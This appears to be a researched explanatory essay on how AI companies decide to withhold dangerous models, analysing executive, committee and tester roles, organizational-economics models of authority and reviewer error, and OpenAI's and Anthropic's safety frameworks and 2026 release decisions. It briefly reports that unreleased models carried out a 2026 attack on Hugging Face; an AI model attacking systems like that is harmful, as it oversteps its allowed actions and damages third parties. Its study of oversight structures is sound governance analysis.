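# Who decides to withhold a dangerous AI model: executives, committees and research teams inside AI companies

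## The decision to withhold a model and the three ways it can be reached

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, test new models before release for dangerous abilities, including helping a novice make a biological weapon and breaking into computer networks without human help. Sometimes the results, or fears about them, lead a company to withhold a finished or nearly finished model from the general public. It may shelve the model, delay it, or give it only to chosen users. These count as withholding only if the reason is the model's risks, and not, for example, a lack of computing power to serve it, though outsiders may find the two reasons hard to distinguish.

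Outsiders seldom learn who decided to withhold a model. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) traced the delay to concerns "voiced by its researchers", while *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News) presented it as the company's choice. Neither article named anyone who made the decision.

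### One announcement, three histories

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on the first of the month. Three weeks before the launch, its testers find that the model can break into well-defended corporate networks when given only a goal. The launch does not happen, and the company publishes a short notice: "Our testing showed that this model needs stronger safeguards, and we have decided to delay its release."

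In a top-down decision, executives start the process of withholding a model, before or without a recommendation from below. The chief executive may have told her deputies a month earlier that she would not ship a model this strong until the company had better monitoring, and then waited for a good moment to say so in public. The testers' finding was the reason stated in the notice, but she would have withheld the model without it.

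Or the executive may have had no view at all. The testers sent their report to a safety committee, as they do for every model. The committee judged the safeguards too weak and recommended a delay, and she signed. In this committee decision, a standing procedure carried the finding from the testers to the executive, without a quarrel or any need for courage.

The decision may also have gone much less smoothly. The committee read the report and was content to launch with some extra monitoring. The lead tester disagreed and wrote to the head of research. When he heard nothing, he went to the chief executive. Two colleagues told her they would not put their names on the system card, the report on capabilities and safety tests that a developer publishes with a model. She then agreed to withhold the model. In a bottom-up decision like this one, researchers or testers raise a warning and those above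 them accept it.

To tell the three cases apart, it is more useful to ask what would have happened without the test result, the committee or the lead tester's objection than to ask who spoke first or who signed. The test result, the signature and the notice are the same in every case, and the testers always have the finding before the committee does. A chief executive who had already decided to wait would have waited without the test result. One who had no view would probably have launched on time without the committee, because nobody would have brought her the matter. If the lead tester had not objected, the committee's milder advice would have stood. These claims concern events that did not occur, so readers can hardly verify them from a press release.

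### Which decision?

"Holding back a model" can refer to at least five decisions: whether to start training it, whether to pause training, whether to let the company's own staff use it before or without a public release (internal deployment), whether to release it to selected users, and whether to release it to everyone. A company can do any one of these without the others. For example, it can withhold a model from the public for a year while its engineers use it every day.

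More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates described two separate arguments to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. One was over whether to stop releasing the strongest models and reserve them for internal deployment, and the other was over whether to train new ones at all. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and mentioned that the company had delayed pretraining, the first long stage of training, for a recent model to allow for more security. The point about internal use is fair, since Mills notes that unreleased models carried out the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers, even though the public had no access to them.

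Companies' written rules also treat the stages differently. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each area of risk. A model that reaches High for cyberattacks needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders can have access to it, and safeguards against the model itself misbehaving before large-scale internal deployment. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. One test result could therefore affect decisions about release, internal deployment and further development, with a different condition for each.

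Different people may make these decisions. A head of research might control training runs, while a security chief controls staff access, a commercial team chooses the selected customers, and the chief executive decides on general release. In such a company, a researcher could be responsible for a training pause but have no part in the later decision to withhold the model. Selected release is the easiest to misdescribe, because the same decision releases a model to fifty organizations and withholds it from everyone else.

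### Roles and kinds of authority

Somebody has to test the model, somebody recommends what to do about the results, and somebody decides. Others may oversee the decision or have the right to reverse it, and it also matters who appoints all these people. The Straits Times' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse CEO decisions* describes OpenAI's arrangement as of December 2023. The company's testing team was to send a monthly report to a new advisory group, which would pass recommendations to the chief executive, Sam Altman, and to the board. Executives would make the decisions, and the board could reverse them.

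The 2025 framework keeps that outline and adds detail. Test results go into a Capabilities Report, and the planned protections into a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee drawn from across the company, reviews both and makes a recommendation. "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes every final decision. The board may reverse those decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may review them and demand information. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. A committee decision at OpenAI is therefore never wholly separate from executive choice, though this does not show that the members give timid advice. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes determinations under its framework, the Responsible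 Scaling Policy (RSP).

A chart of such roles describes formal authority, the right under written rules to make a decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes this from real authority, or effective control over decisions. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things, she will approve his proposal for fear of choosing something worse, which gives him real authority. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency also shift real authority to subordinates, because a busy superior has little time to find things out for herself.

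At the invented company, a chief executive who has three weeks left before launch and cannot judge a cyberattack test herself may sign whatever the committee sends her. If she does, she has formal authority but the committee has real authority. The committee may depend on the testers in the same way if it relies on their summary of what the model did. So although her signature is good evidence that she was entitled to decide, it doesn't reliably show who made the decision.

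Stop authority is the narrower power to halt a release or an activity without a superior's consent. A factory worker who may stop the production line has it. The lead tester in the invented case did not, so he had to use escalation, which means passing a concern up the hierarchy until someone with authority acts on it. At OpenAI the SAG has no stop authority either, but the company gave some to its directors. OpenAI (2025) dates the announcement of the SSC to May 2024, and Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, a Dutch news report, describes how the company then made it an independent board committee with the power to delay releases until they met safety criteria. This power sits above the chief executive, far from the people who run the tests, who must rely on their reports or on complaints. Under the 2025 framework, any employee may raise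 a concern about a violation and may ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation.

An override is a superior's decision to go against a recommendation from a committee or team. An executive who withholds a model that a committee had cleared has overridden the committee, although the word more readily suggests launching a model that the committee wanted to withhold. Such an override would be the purest form of a top-down decision to withhold.

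### The default

A company also has to decide whether, if nobody acts, a model ships on its planned date or waits for approval. Suppose the testers in the invented case need five weeks to find out how serious their finding is, and the launch is three weeks away. If models ship by default, the testers must persuade someone to intervene before they have finished their work. If models need approval, the testers can keep testing, and the people who want the launch must argue that the evidence is already good enough.

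OpenAI's framework leans toward waiting. The company may not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The rule applies only when a deployment could plausibly reach a threshold and an earlier Safeguards Report does not already address the risks. The SAG decides whether the rule applies in unclear cases. It cannot hold up a model by failing to reach a view, which the framework calls a "filibuster", because leadership may decide without it. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on whether the safeguards are sufficient.

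The default affects what outsiders can infer when a model is unreleased. If models need approval before release, one can stay unreleased for months because testing is unfinished and the committee has not met. Nobody has decided to withhold it, so asking who held it back would be slightly misleading. But if a company releases models unless someone stops them, then someone intervened to stop each withheld model.

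### Why the path matters

How a company decides to withhold a model matters even if that model stays off the market, because the company will face the same decision with its next model, perhaps with different people in charge and more money at stake. Restraint that depends on one chief executive's convictions lasts only as long as she keeps both the convictions and the job. A committee can preserve that restraint after she leaves, provided that her successor appoints similarly cautious members and keeps listening to them. Bottom-up restraint from research teams can also survive a change of chief executive, but it requires people who understand the tests and whom executives find hard to ignore. A company may have only four or five such people, and it could lose them to competitors.

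The three paths differ in how well they withstand a commercial deadline. The lead tester can object to a launch date but cannot change it, and much the same is true of a committee that can only make recommendations. The chief executive can forgo a quarter's revenue on her own authority, so top-down restraint may be the strongest kind while she supports it, but the weakest once she stops. Employees of several frontier companies told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". Both are predictions about executives, and one past delay is weak evidence for either unless executives were clearly responsible for it.

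A reorganization at OpenAI shows why it matters how a company reaches the decision to withhold a model. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (August 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, saying it still had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety. Neither side disputed that senior staff inside existing teams were now responsible for areas such as biology and cyber. The previous head of safety had left in July, and a stock market listing was expected. In early August OpenAI slowed its next model because of its cyber capabilities, but TNW noted that the company did not say who had made that decision.

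Whether the reorganization weakened OpenAI's restraint depends on who was behind the slowdown, and that information is missing. If executives had resolved to go slowly, how the testing teams were organized may have mattered little. If the slowdown came from specialists whose warnings used to be gathered in one place, scattering those specialists could make the next warning easier to miss. TNW also makes the opposite case, that people can file warnings with a central team and then forget them, while experts who sit beside the engineers may get a quicker hearing. Knowing how the teams are organized isn't enough to tell which of these accounts is right.

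### Mixed cases and decisions that start outside

Most real decisions probably mix the paths. A cautious chief executive may appoint a cautious committee and pay for a large testing team, and then receive the warnings she hoped for. A tester may escalate a concern because he has heard that the chief executive is wavering. The labels work best for identifying which part of the process was most necessary to the outcome.

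The decision may also start outside the company. In April 2026 Anthropic wanted to widen access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it had judged too dangerous for wide release. Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic's Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model* reported that the plan would add roughly 70 organizations to the existing 50 or so, and that administration officials opposed it on security grounds. Some also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without hampering the government's own use. An official confirmed the opposition in *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026). Because the objection was not an order, Anthropic still formally decided who got access, though it is unclear how much real authority it had left.

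On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar every foreign national from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers in order to comply. Fable 5 was already on the market, so the order led to a withdrawal rather than a blocked launch. The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted internal deployment too. Anthropic disagreed with the decision and maintained that Fable's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any model it had deployed before. Two weeks later, Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the government was letting some American companies have Mythos, which meant that the government was deciding who could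 use the model during those weeks.

An investor may have helped to prompt the US government's crackdown on Anthropic's models. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* carried a Reuters report that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, was among several technology leaders who raised security concerns about the models with senior officials that week. Amazon is one of Anthropic's main investors and supplies much of its computing, according to Techzine's *Amazon warned government about Anthropic models*. Amazon would not confirm that the talks took place. The report relies on one unnamed source and does not establish that officials acted because of what Jassy told them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a different reason for the crackdown, saying that Anthropic had not done enough to fix the security problem.

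## What formal models of organizations predict

Economists and philosophers have built simple mathematical models of who controls a group's decision and how often the group gets it wrong. Each model assumes a structure, such as three reviewers who must all agree, and derives the consequences. The models help in interpreting the evidence because they show how quite different distributions of power can produce the same public record, but they can't show which structure OpenAI or Anthropic has.

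### Who knows enough to decide

Aghion and Tirole model their distinction between formal and real authority. A superior and a subordinate must choose one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike until someone investigates, and some are bad enough that an uninformed person would rather choose none than pick blindly. The superior learns the facts with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior learns them, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate does, he proposes his favorite and she approves it. He therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e.

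Suppose the chief executive of the invented company has a 30% chance of finding out how dangerous a model is, and the testers have an 80% chance. She then controls 30% of decisions, and the testers control 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. In the remaining 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%, nobody knows how dangerous the model is. In Aghion and Tirole's setup nothing happens in those cases, but at an AI company the default determines whether the model is released.

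Formal authority affects only a minority of decisions in this example. If the company gave the testers the final say, they would control 80% of decisions, and the chief executive would control only the 6% in which she alone knew the facts. The remaining 14%, in which neither side knows the facts, would not change. Control would shift only in the 24% of cases in which both sides know the facts, and the outcome would change only where they also disagree. So an outsider who learns that the chief executive has the final say learns who would win a disagreement in at most 24% of cases.

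E and e also depend on each other. The subordinate investigates until the cost of a little more effort equals (1 − E)b, where b is his benefit from getting his way. As E rises, this amount shrinks and he tries less hard. By this reasoning, testers may search less if the chief executive personally examines every test result, because they seldom get to decide. Aghion and Tirole note that closer checking instead improves behavior in what economists call monitoring, where everyone knows beforehand what counts as misconduct. Safety testing probably involves both, since running a fixed list of tests resembles monitoring, while looking for a danger nobody has thought of depends on initiative.

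Aghion and Tirole point out that urgency cuts short a superior's own investigation, so a subordinate with something to hide might submit his proposal late. They add that a superior who understood this would be more suspicious of late proposals. A product team that hands over its safety paperwork two days before launch might be hiding something, or it might just be behind schedule.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that formal authority stays at the top of a company because a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, and that any power further down rests on promises both sides find it worthwhile to keep. If they are right, a safety committee under a chief executive can stop launches only as long as she prefers to keep her word. OpenAI makes this limit explicit in a written rule that leadership may act without its committee. The argument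 applies less to a board, which sits above the chief executive.

### How reviewers' mistakes combine

Disagreement about goals is not the only reason that structure matters. People who want exactly the same thing still make mistakes, and *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, compares how those mistakes add up in centralized and decentralized organizations. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees. Each of n reviewers can approve a bad project or reject a good one, and the project goes ahead if at least k of them approve. If each reviewer approves independently with probability p, the probability that it goes ahead is the sum, for every j from k to n, of

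C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways of choosing j reviewers out of n.

In this example, the project is the release of a model, and each reviewer catches a dangerous model 70% of the time and wrongly objects to a safe one 10% of the time. These rates are invented, but the rest is calculated from them.

| Who can release the model | Dangerous models released | Safe models stopped |
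|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 30% | 10% |
| Three reviewers, each with a veto | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| Three reviewers by majority | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| Any one of three reviewers | 65.7% | 0.1% |

With vetoes, a model is released only if all three reviewers approve it, which happens for 2.7% of dangerous models (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) and 72.9% of safe ones (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The bottom row shows the case where an executive can ask one reviewer after another until one approves.

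A majority of three releases fewer dangerous models and stops fewer safe ones than a single reviewer does. Compared with a majority, a veto releases 18.9 percentage points fewer of the dangerous models but stops 24.3 points more of the safe ones. If one model in ten is dangerous, the veto is the better rule when releasing a dangerous model is more than about 12 times as bad as stopping a safe one. If only one in a hundred is dangerous, the ratio has to exceed about 127. These ratios compare average harm, so a danger that seldom leads to actual harm counts for less. Similarly, Sah and Stiglitz conclude that, in general, a company should require at least a majority if an unscreened project would lose money on average and reviewers pass bad projects more readily than they reject good ones.

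The order of review can mislead anyone trying to work out who stops models. Suppose the three reviewers with vetoes look at the model in turn, first the testers, then the committee, then the chief executive. The error rates stay the same, but the testers stop 70% of dangerous models, the committee 21%, and the chief executive about 6%, because few dangerous models reach her. The testers would account for 72% of these stops even though all three reviewers are equally vigilant. One should therefore expect mostly bottom-up stops at any company whose testers look first, including one whose chief executive would have stopped most of the same models herself.

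### Reviewers who share data and an employer

The low figure for vetoes depends on reviewers making mistakes independently, which is unlikely within one AI company because they usually read the same test report. For example, the report might fail to reveal the danger in 20% of cases, so that every reviewer misses it, while in the other cases each reviewer independently misses it 12.5% of the time. Each reviewer's overall miss rate would still be 30%, but three vetoes would let through 20.2% of dangerous models instead of 2.7%. Adding reviewers could not bring that figure below 20%, but a second team running its own tests could. Reviewers who share data are also more likely to object mistakenly to the same models, so vetoes would stop fewer safe models than the table suggests.

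Working for the same company can have a similar effect, even if the reviewers don't share a report. All three may hold shares in the company, and all three know the launch date. The same person may also have appointed them. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, find that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralized. A capable appointer does a lot of good in such a system, and presumably a poor one does a lot of damage. If the same holds for reviewers, a change of chief executive could affect how much protection they give, even if there are still three of them.

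Reviewers may also put in less effort when they know others are checking. Aghion and Tirole find a similar effect among co-owners, who each receive only part of the benefit of supervision and so may supervise less. If having two colleagues lowered each reviewer's catch rate from 70% to 50%, three independent vetoes would miss 12.5% of dangerous models. That is still lower than one diligent reviewer's miss rate, but much higher than the rate in the table.

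### Warnings that travel up a chain

In a hierarchy as Sah and Stiglitz define it, a project needs approval at every level. If each level approves it with probability p, its chance of final approval is p raised to the number of levels. The same rule applies to a warning that has to pass through several managers. If each of four managers passes it on with probability 0.8, it gets through 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of the time, so most warnings are lost even though each manager passes on most of the ones they receive. The warnings that get through may be weaker, because, as Sah and Stiglitz remark, what one person hears is almost never quite what another meant.

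A longer chain of managers makes a dangerous release less likely if every manager must approve it, but more likely if every manager must pass on a warning for it to be stopped. Suppose the same four managers must each approve a release, and each has the same 0.8 probability of refusing to release a dangerous model. The model is released only if all four fail to refuse, which happens 0.16% of the time. When all four had to pass a warning up the chain, it failed to arrive 59% of the time. Real managers do not err independently, so both figures are too extreme, but the direction of the difference holds.

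Shortening the chain from four levels to two raises the share of warnings that arrive to 64%. A company could also keep all four levels and let the lead tester write directly to the chief executive. If she takes in such a message 80% of the time, the warning gets through by at least one of the two routes 88% of the time. The drawback is that the managers in between no longer filter out mistaken warnings. If each of four levels passed on a mistaken warning half the time, only 6% of mistaken warnings would reach her through all four.

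### Anticipated reactions

So far the reviewers and testers have reported what they think. But people often guess what a superior will accept and adjust their behavior in advance, without being ordered to. Political scientists call this influence *anticipated reactions*. Suppose that over several years the testers have serious doubts about ten models, four because of cyberattacks and six because of biological weapons. They know the chief executive worries about cyberattacks and considers the biological risk overblown, so they never mention their doubts about the six. They recommend withholding the other four, and she agrees every time.

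A decision to withhold a model can start with researchers and still reflect what the leader wants. The chief executive's known opinions determined which four of the testers' ten doubts became warnings, and under someone with the opposite opinions the testers would have pushed the other six. The company's files would show that the testers gave four warnings and that all four were accepted, so an observer would reasonably conclude that the testers decide which models the company withholds. That is partly true, because the four models might well have shipped without the warnings.

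Silence is just as hard to interpret. If no tester objected to a launch, perhaps none of them found a problem, or perhaps they all expected to be overruled. A tester may have what psychologists call psychological safety, the confidence that nobody will punish him for speaking up, and still not bother to write a memo that he expects to change nothing.

Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring subordinates' real authority by counting how often superiors overrule them, but add that the count needs correcting for self-censorship, because people don't propose what they know their superiors will reject. A committee that its chief executive has never overruled may have enormous influence, or it may have none because its members only recommend what she already wants.

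Their model also predicts when subordinates share what they know. Suppose the tester has early information that would make it easier for the chief executive to investigate. Telling her makes her more likely to take over the decision. He gains from that only if β, the fraction of his preferred outcome's value that he expects to get when she chooses, is greater than e, which is again his own chance of learning the facts. If e is 0.8, a tester who expects to get 90% of that value will tell her, while one who expects half will keep quiet and hope that she approves his eventual recommendation without looking closely.

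If the tester had formal authority to halt a launch, he would not need to keep quiet to stop the executive from using his information to overrule him. Giving testers this authority may therefore make them more open with executives they distrust, a benefit separate from any dangerous models they catch directly. This argument assumes that the tester wants control over the outcome. A tester who mainly wants someone else to take responsibility might behave differently.

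### The case against a veto for everyone

Even if vetoes catch many dangerous models, giving one to every researcher would create a problem described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). In the paper's example, twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits outweigh the costs and cools the planet. All twenty may be acting for the common good. But when anyone can act alone, the person with the most favorable estimate decides for everybody, and that estimate is likely to be too favorable. Similarly, if every researcher could veto a release, the one with the least favorable estimate would decide for the company.

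In their model, each person's estimate equals the true value of the action plus a random error. If the action's harm equals one standard deviation of that error (the typical size of a mistake), there is about a 50% chance that at least one of four people will take it anyway. Vetoes create the same problem "with merely the sign reversed", because the most pessimistic person then decides. At the invented rates in the table, ten independent reviewers with vetoes would stop 65% of safe models, and fifty would stop nearly all.

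But a wrongful release is often harder to reverse than a wrongful stop. Bostrom and colleagues say that the unilateralist's curse is worse when an action is irreversible. A company that wrongly delays a launch can usually go ahead a month later. If it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it can't recall the copies. A company can more easily shut off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, but this doesn't undo what people have already done with it. So a wrongful stop will often do less harm than a wrongful release, and where it does, the case for vetoes is stronger.

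The reply works better when a few people hold vetoes than when fifty do, because a delay that any of fifty people can renew may never end, which amounts to shelving the model. Delay can also do harm, for instance by keeping a tool for finding security flaws from the people who would fix them.

Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. People can pool their information before anyone acts. They can also set a higher bar for acting alone. Under one set of assumptions, one of two people should act alone only if the action looks good by about half a standard deviation, and one of four only if it looks good by a full standard deviation. Or they can hold a majority vote, which does nearly as well in the simulations as knowing the action's true value, though it corrects people's biases only if those biases are at least partly independent.

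A company could also let any tester halt a launch for two weeks and then have a majority decide. This resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, in which a subordinate may act without permission and the superior can reverse the decision at some loss. In the reviewer example, the majority would still release 21.6% of dangerous models after the two weeks unless somebody used the time to run better tests.

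Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own principle, that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissenters whom their contemporaries opposed. For example, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have kept quiet if he had deferred to colleagues with the same access. The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of lone action better than its failures, and that past societies may have discouraged it so strongly that the curse did some good by counteracting that pressure. They accept that telling members of a group to defer makes matters worse where the group already leans against acting alone.

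The curse arises among people who act on their own estimates, and testers who drop six warnings out of ten because they expect to lose are not acting on theirs. Giving each tester a veto might therefore cause far fewer needless delays than the arithmetic implies, and urging testers to defer to the majority might deprive the company of the few warnings it still gets.

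## What the companies' written rules say about who decides

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or his delegate makes the final decision on a release, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only advises. The framework describes in detail what the group does before a decision reaches him, but includes little about what happens if he and the group disagree. Anthropic's policy involves different people and, since February 2026, makes part of the company's restraint depend on what its competitors do.

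### From a test result to a launch at OpenAI

If OpenAI had built the model in the invented case, which breaks into well-defended corporate networks when given only a goal, the model would go through the whole procedure in version 2 of the framework. That version, adopted in April 2025, covers every frontier model the company plans to release. The procedure starts with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI has set in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a danger threshold. The SAG receives the scores in the Capabilities Report, with notes on anything that affects how to interpret them.

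The group can then conclude that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards. It can also conclude that the model hasn't crossed one, though the framework describes this option only for models whose scores stayed below the mark. Or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies by an outside organization. The group also considers how sound the tests were, so the scores alone don't determine its decision.

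The testers' finding in the invented case closely matches OpenAI's description of Critical cyber capability, which includes carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal. If the SAG agreed, the launch date would hardly matter, because a Critical rating affects development as well as release. If it rated the model High instead, the release could still go ahead, and the group would review the Safeguards Report, which describes how the model could cause severe harm, how well each protection works, how much risk remains, and what the information doesn't cover.

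The SAG then recommends deployment if it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. If it isn't sure, it can request further tests of the safeguards. If it finds them insufficient, it can recommend better ones or "alternative deployment conditions". None of these options is an outright recommendation against release, although a finding of insufficient safeguards amounts to one until somebody improves them. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm.

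The alternative deployment conditions that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommends could include limiting who can use a model. OpenAI counts restricting access to trusted people as a safeguard, but doing so also withholds the model from everyone else. If the SAG wanted to keep a model from the general public, it could therefore record its advice as a recommendation to deploy the model to selected customers, and anyone who later searched the files for recommendations against release would miss it.

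Everything then goes to the chief executive or his delegate, whose duties include "accepting any residual risks". The framework forbids him to deploy a model rated High without sufficient safeguards. But he also has the final say on which safeguards are sufficient, so the rule constrains a careless chief executive much less than a careful one.

The directors can reverse his decision, but it doesn't automatically go to them, even when he rejects the SAG's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gets "visibility into processes" and may ask for more, but it can use that power well only if it knows there is something to ask about.

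The lead tester's position is even weaker. If he thinks the SAG has misjudged the model, he can raise a concern about how OpenAI is implementing the framework, and the company promises to investigate it appropriately. The framework sets no deadline for the investigation and doesn't suspend the launch while it continues. With three weeks to go, he might do better to find an ally on the SAG, which the framework describes as a group of OpenAI leaders.

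The SAG makes some early decisions itself. It approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and it can ask for deep dives when a model may be nearing the Critical level. These decisions affect which warnings can arise. If the SAG approves a threat model that leaves out some kind of attack, the testers may never look for it, and the chief executive would then have no warning about it to overrule.

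### What changed after 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) already made the chief executive the default decision-maker and let leadership act without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). OpenAI has since changed the testing and reporting arrangements. Under the beta version, a named Preparedness team was responsible for testing and sent a monthly report to the SAG, leadership and the board. When the SAG's chair passed a case to leadership, the board and the Preparedness team were to receive it too. Directors would get the appropriate documents "without needing to proactively ask".

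In 2023, the written rules let testers report to the directors without going through the chief executive, so a warning could reach the board even if he disliked it. In the earlier calculation, a direct line to the chief executive similarly helped warnings get past middle managers. The board's access was not guaranteed, because leadership could change how often the report appeared. Under the 2025 version, the Capabilities Report goes to the SAG, and OpenAI no longer promises to send the board documents unless the board requests them. OpenAI also dropped a provision that leadership would consult the board when appointing the SAG's members and chair.

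The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also doesn't name the team that runs the tests. In February 2025 OpenAI described a preparedness team whose job was to identify and forecast dangerous capabilities. Two months later the framework mentioned only "our team". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a report that OpenAI disbanded that team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes the report. Disbanding the team would not have broken the 2025 framework, because no clause requires such a team. Under the beta version, it would have left nobody to write the monthly report.

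OpenAI also changed the standard for release. Under the beta version, it rated each model's risk after safeguards on a four-step scale and could not release any model rated above "medium". The 2025 version replaced that ceiling with a judgment on whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In its change log, OpenAI calls the old method of rerunning the capability tests on the protected model "flawed" and prefers to examine each safeguard more closely. This is reasonable on technical grounds, since a model that refuses every question in a test may still answer a determined attacker. But the fixed ceiling also gave a tester who opposed a release a simple argument. A model rated "high" could not ship, so an executive who wanted to ship it would have had to dispute the rating.

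The beta version also called for safety drills, recommended at least once a year, to rehearse the company's response to a fast-moving emergency. OpenAI wanted them to include ways to test that response against "the pressures of our business or our culture". The 2025 version gives drills a lower priority in favor of continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack the company's safeguards. Red-teaming tests whether safeguards break, but a drill might have shown whether executives would stop a profitable launch when the SAG advised it, which is harder to learn without a real case.

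Two imagined cases at the end of the beta version show how OpenAI expected the procedure to run. In one, the Preparedness team finds that a new model poses a high risk of persuading people on a large scale. In the other, it forecasts that a model still in training will reach critical cyber capability within six months, and asks the SAG to hurry. Both times the SAG accepts the evidence, the chief executive or leadership agrees with the SAG, and the board does not overrule the decision. Neither example shows what should happen when there is a disagreement.

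### The power to delay a release

Between the two versions, OpenAI gave its directors a more specific role. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) put the newly independent Safety and Security Committee (SSC) under Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone, and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. Company leadership would brief them on the safety evaluations for major releases. They would also have regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams, so they would not depend entirely on briefings from the executives they were supposed to check.

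The committee would exercise its power to delay a release "along with the full board", so it is unclear whether its four directors could delay a launch over the objections of the rest. The 2025 framework mentions review and reversal but not delay, though OpenAI may have seen no need to repeat a power it had announced elsewhere.

A director who asks to delay a launch by two weeks only has to say that the evidence is incomplete, whereas one who wants to reverse the chief executive's decision has to argue that it was wrong. Reversal also works badly after the launch, because people may already have misused the model. If directors can only reverse decisions, the value of that power depends on whether they hear of a decision before the launch.

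The table shows how OpenAI assigns roles in each of these three documents. "Not stated" means the document does not assign the role to anyone in particular.

| Role | Beta framework, December 2023 | SSC announcement, September 2024 | Framework version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the model | Preparedness team | Not stated | Not stated |
| Recommends | SAG | Not stated | SAG |
| Decides on release | Chief executive or a designee | Not stated | Chief executive or a designee |
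| Oversees | Board | SSC and full board | SSC |
| Can delay or reverse | Board can reverse | SSC, along with the full board, can delay | Board can reverse |
| Appoints the SAG | Leadership, consulting the board | Not stated | Leadership |

### The rules OpenAI was using in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document covers any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, far below what the Preparedness Framework counts as severe harm. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further protections.

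The new document mostly refers back to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework on who judges that risk. It adds a second board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, to oversee risks in the European Union, where the subsidiary provides the company's most capable models. The document doesn't specify whether the Irish directors could keep a model out of Europe if the chief executive wanted to launch it.

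In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said it was doing so because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document much of which dated from 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that Astra, a model close to the Critical level for cyberattacks, prompted the rewrite.

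The rewrite of the framework is later than OpenAI expected. In April 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models became Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave Astra that rating on 1 September 2026, and for the framework it linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. OpenAI had not promised an update, so this broke no rule, but the company rated its first Critical model under a text it had expected to update first. As of mid-November OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor, so Appendix B remains its latest public statement of who decides.

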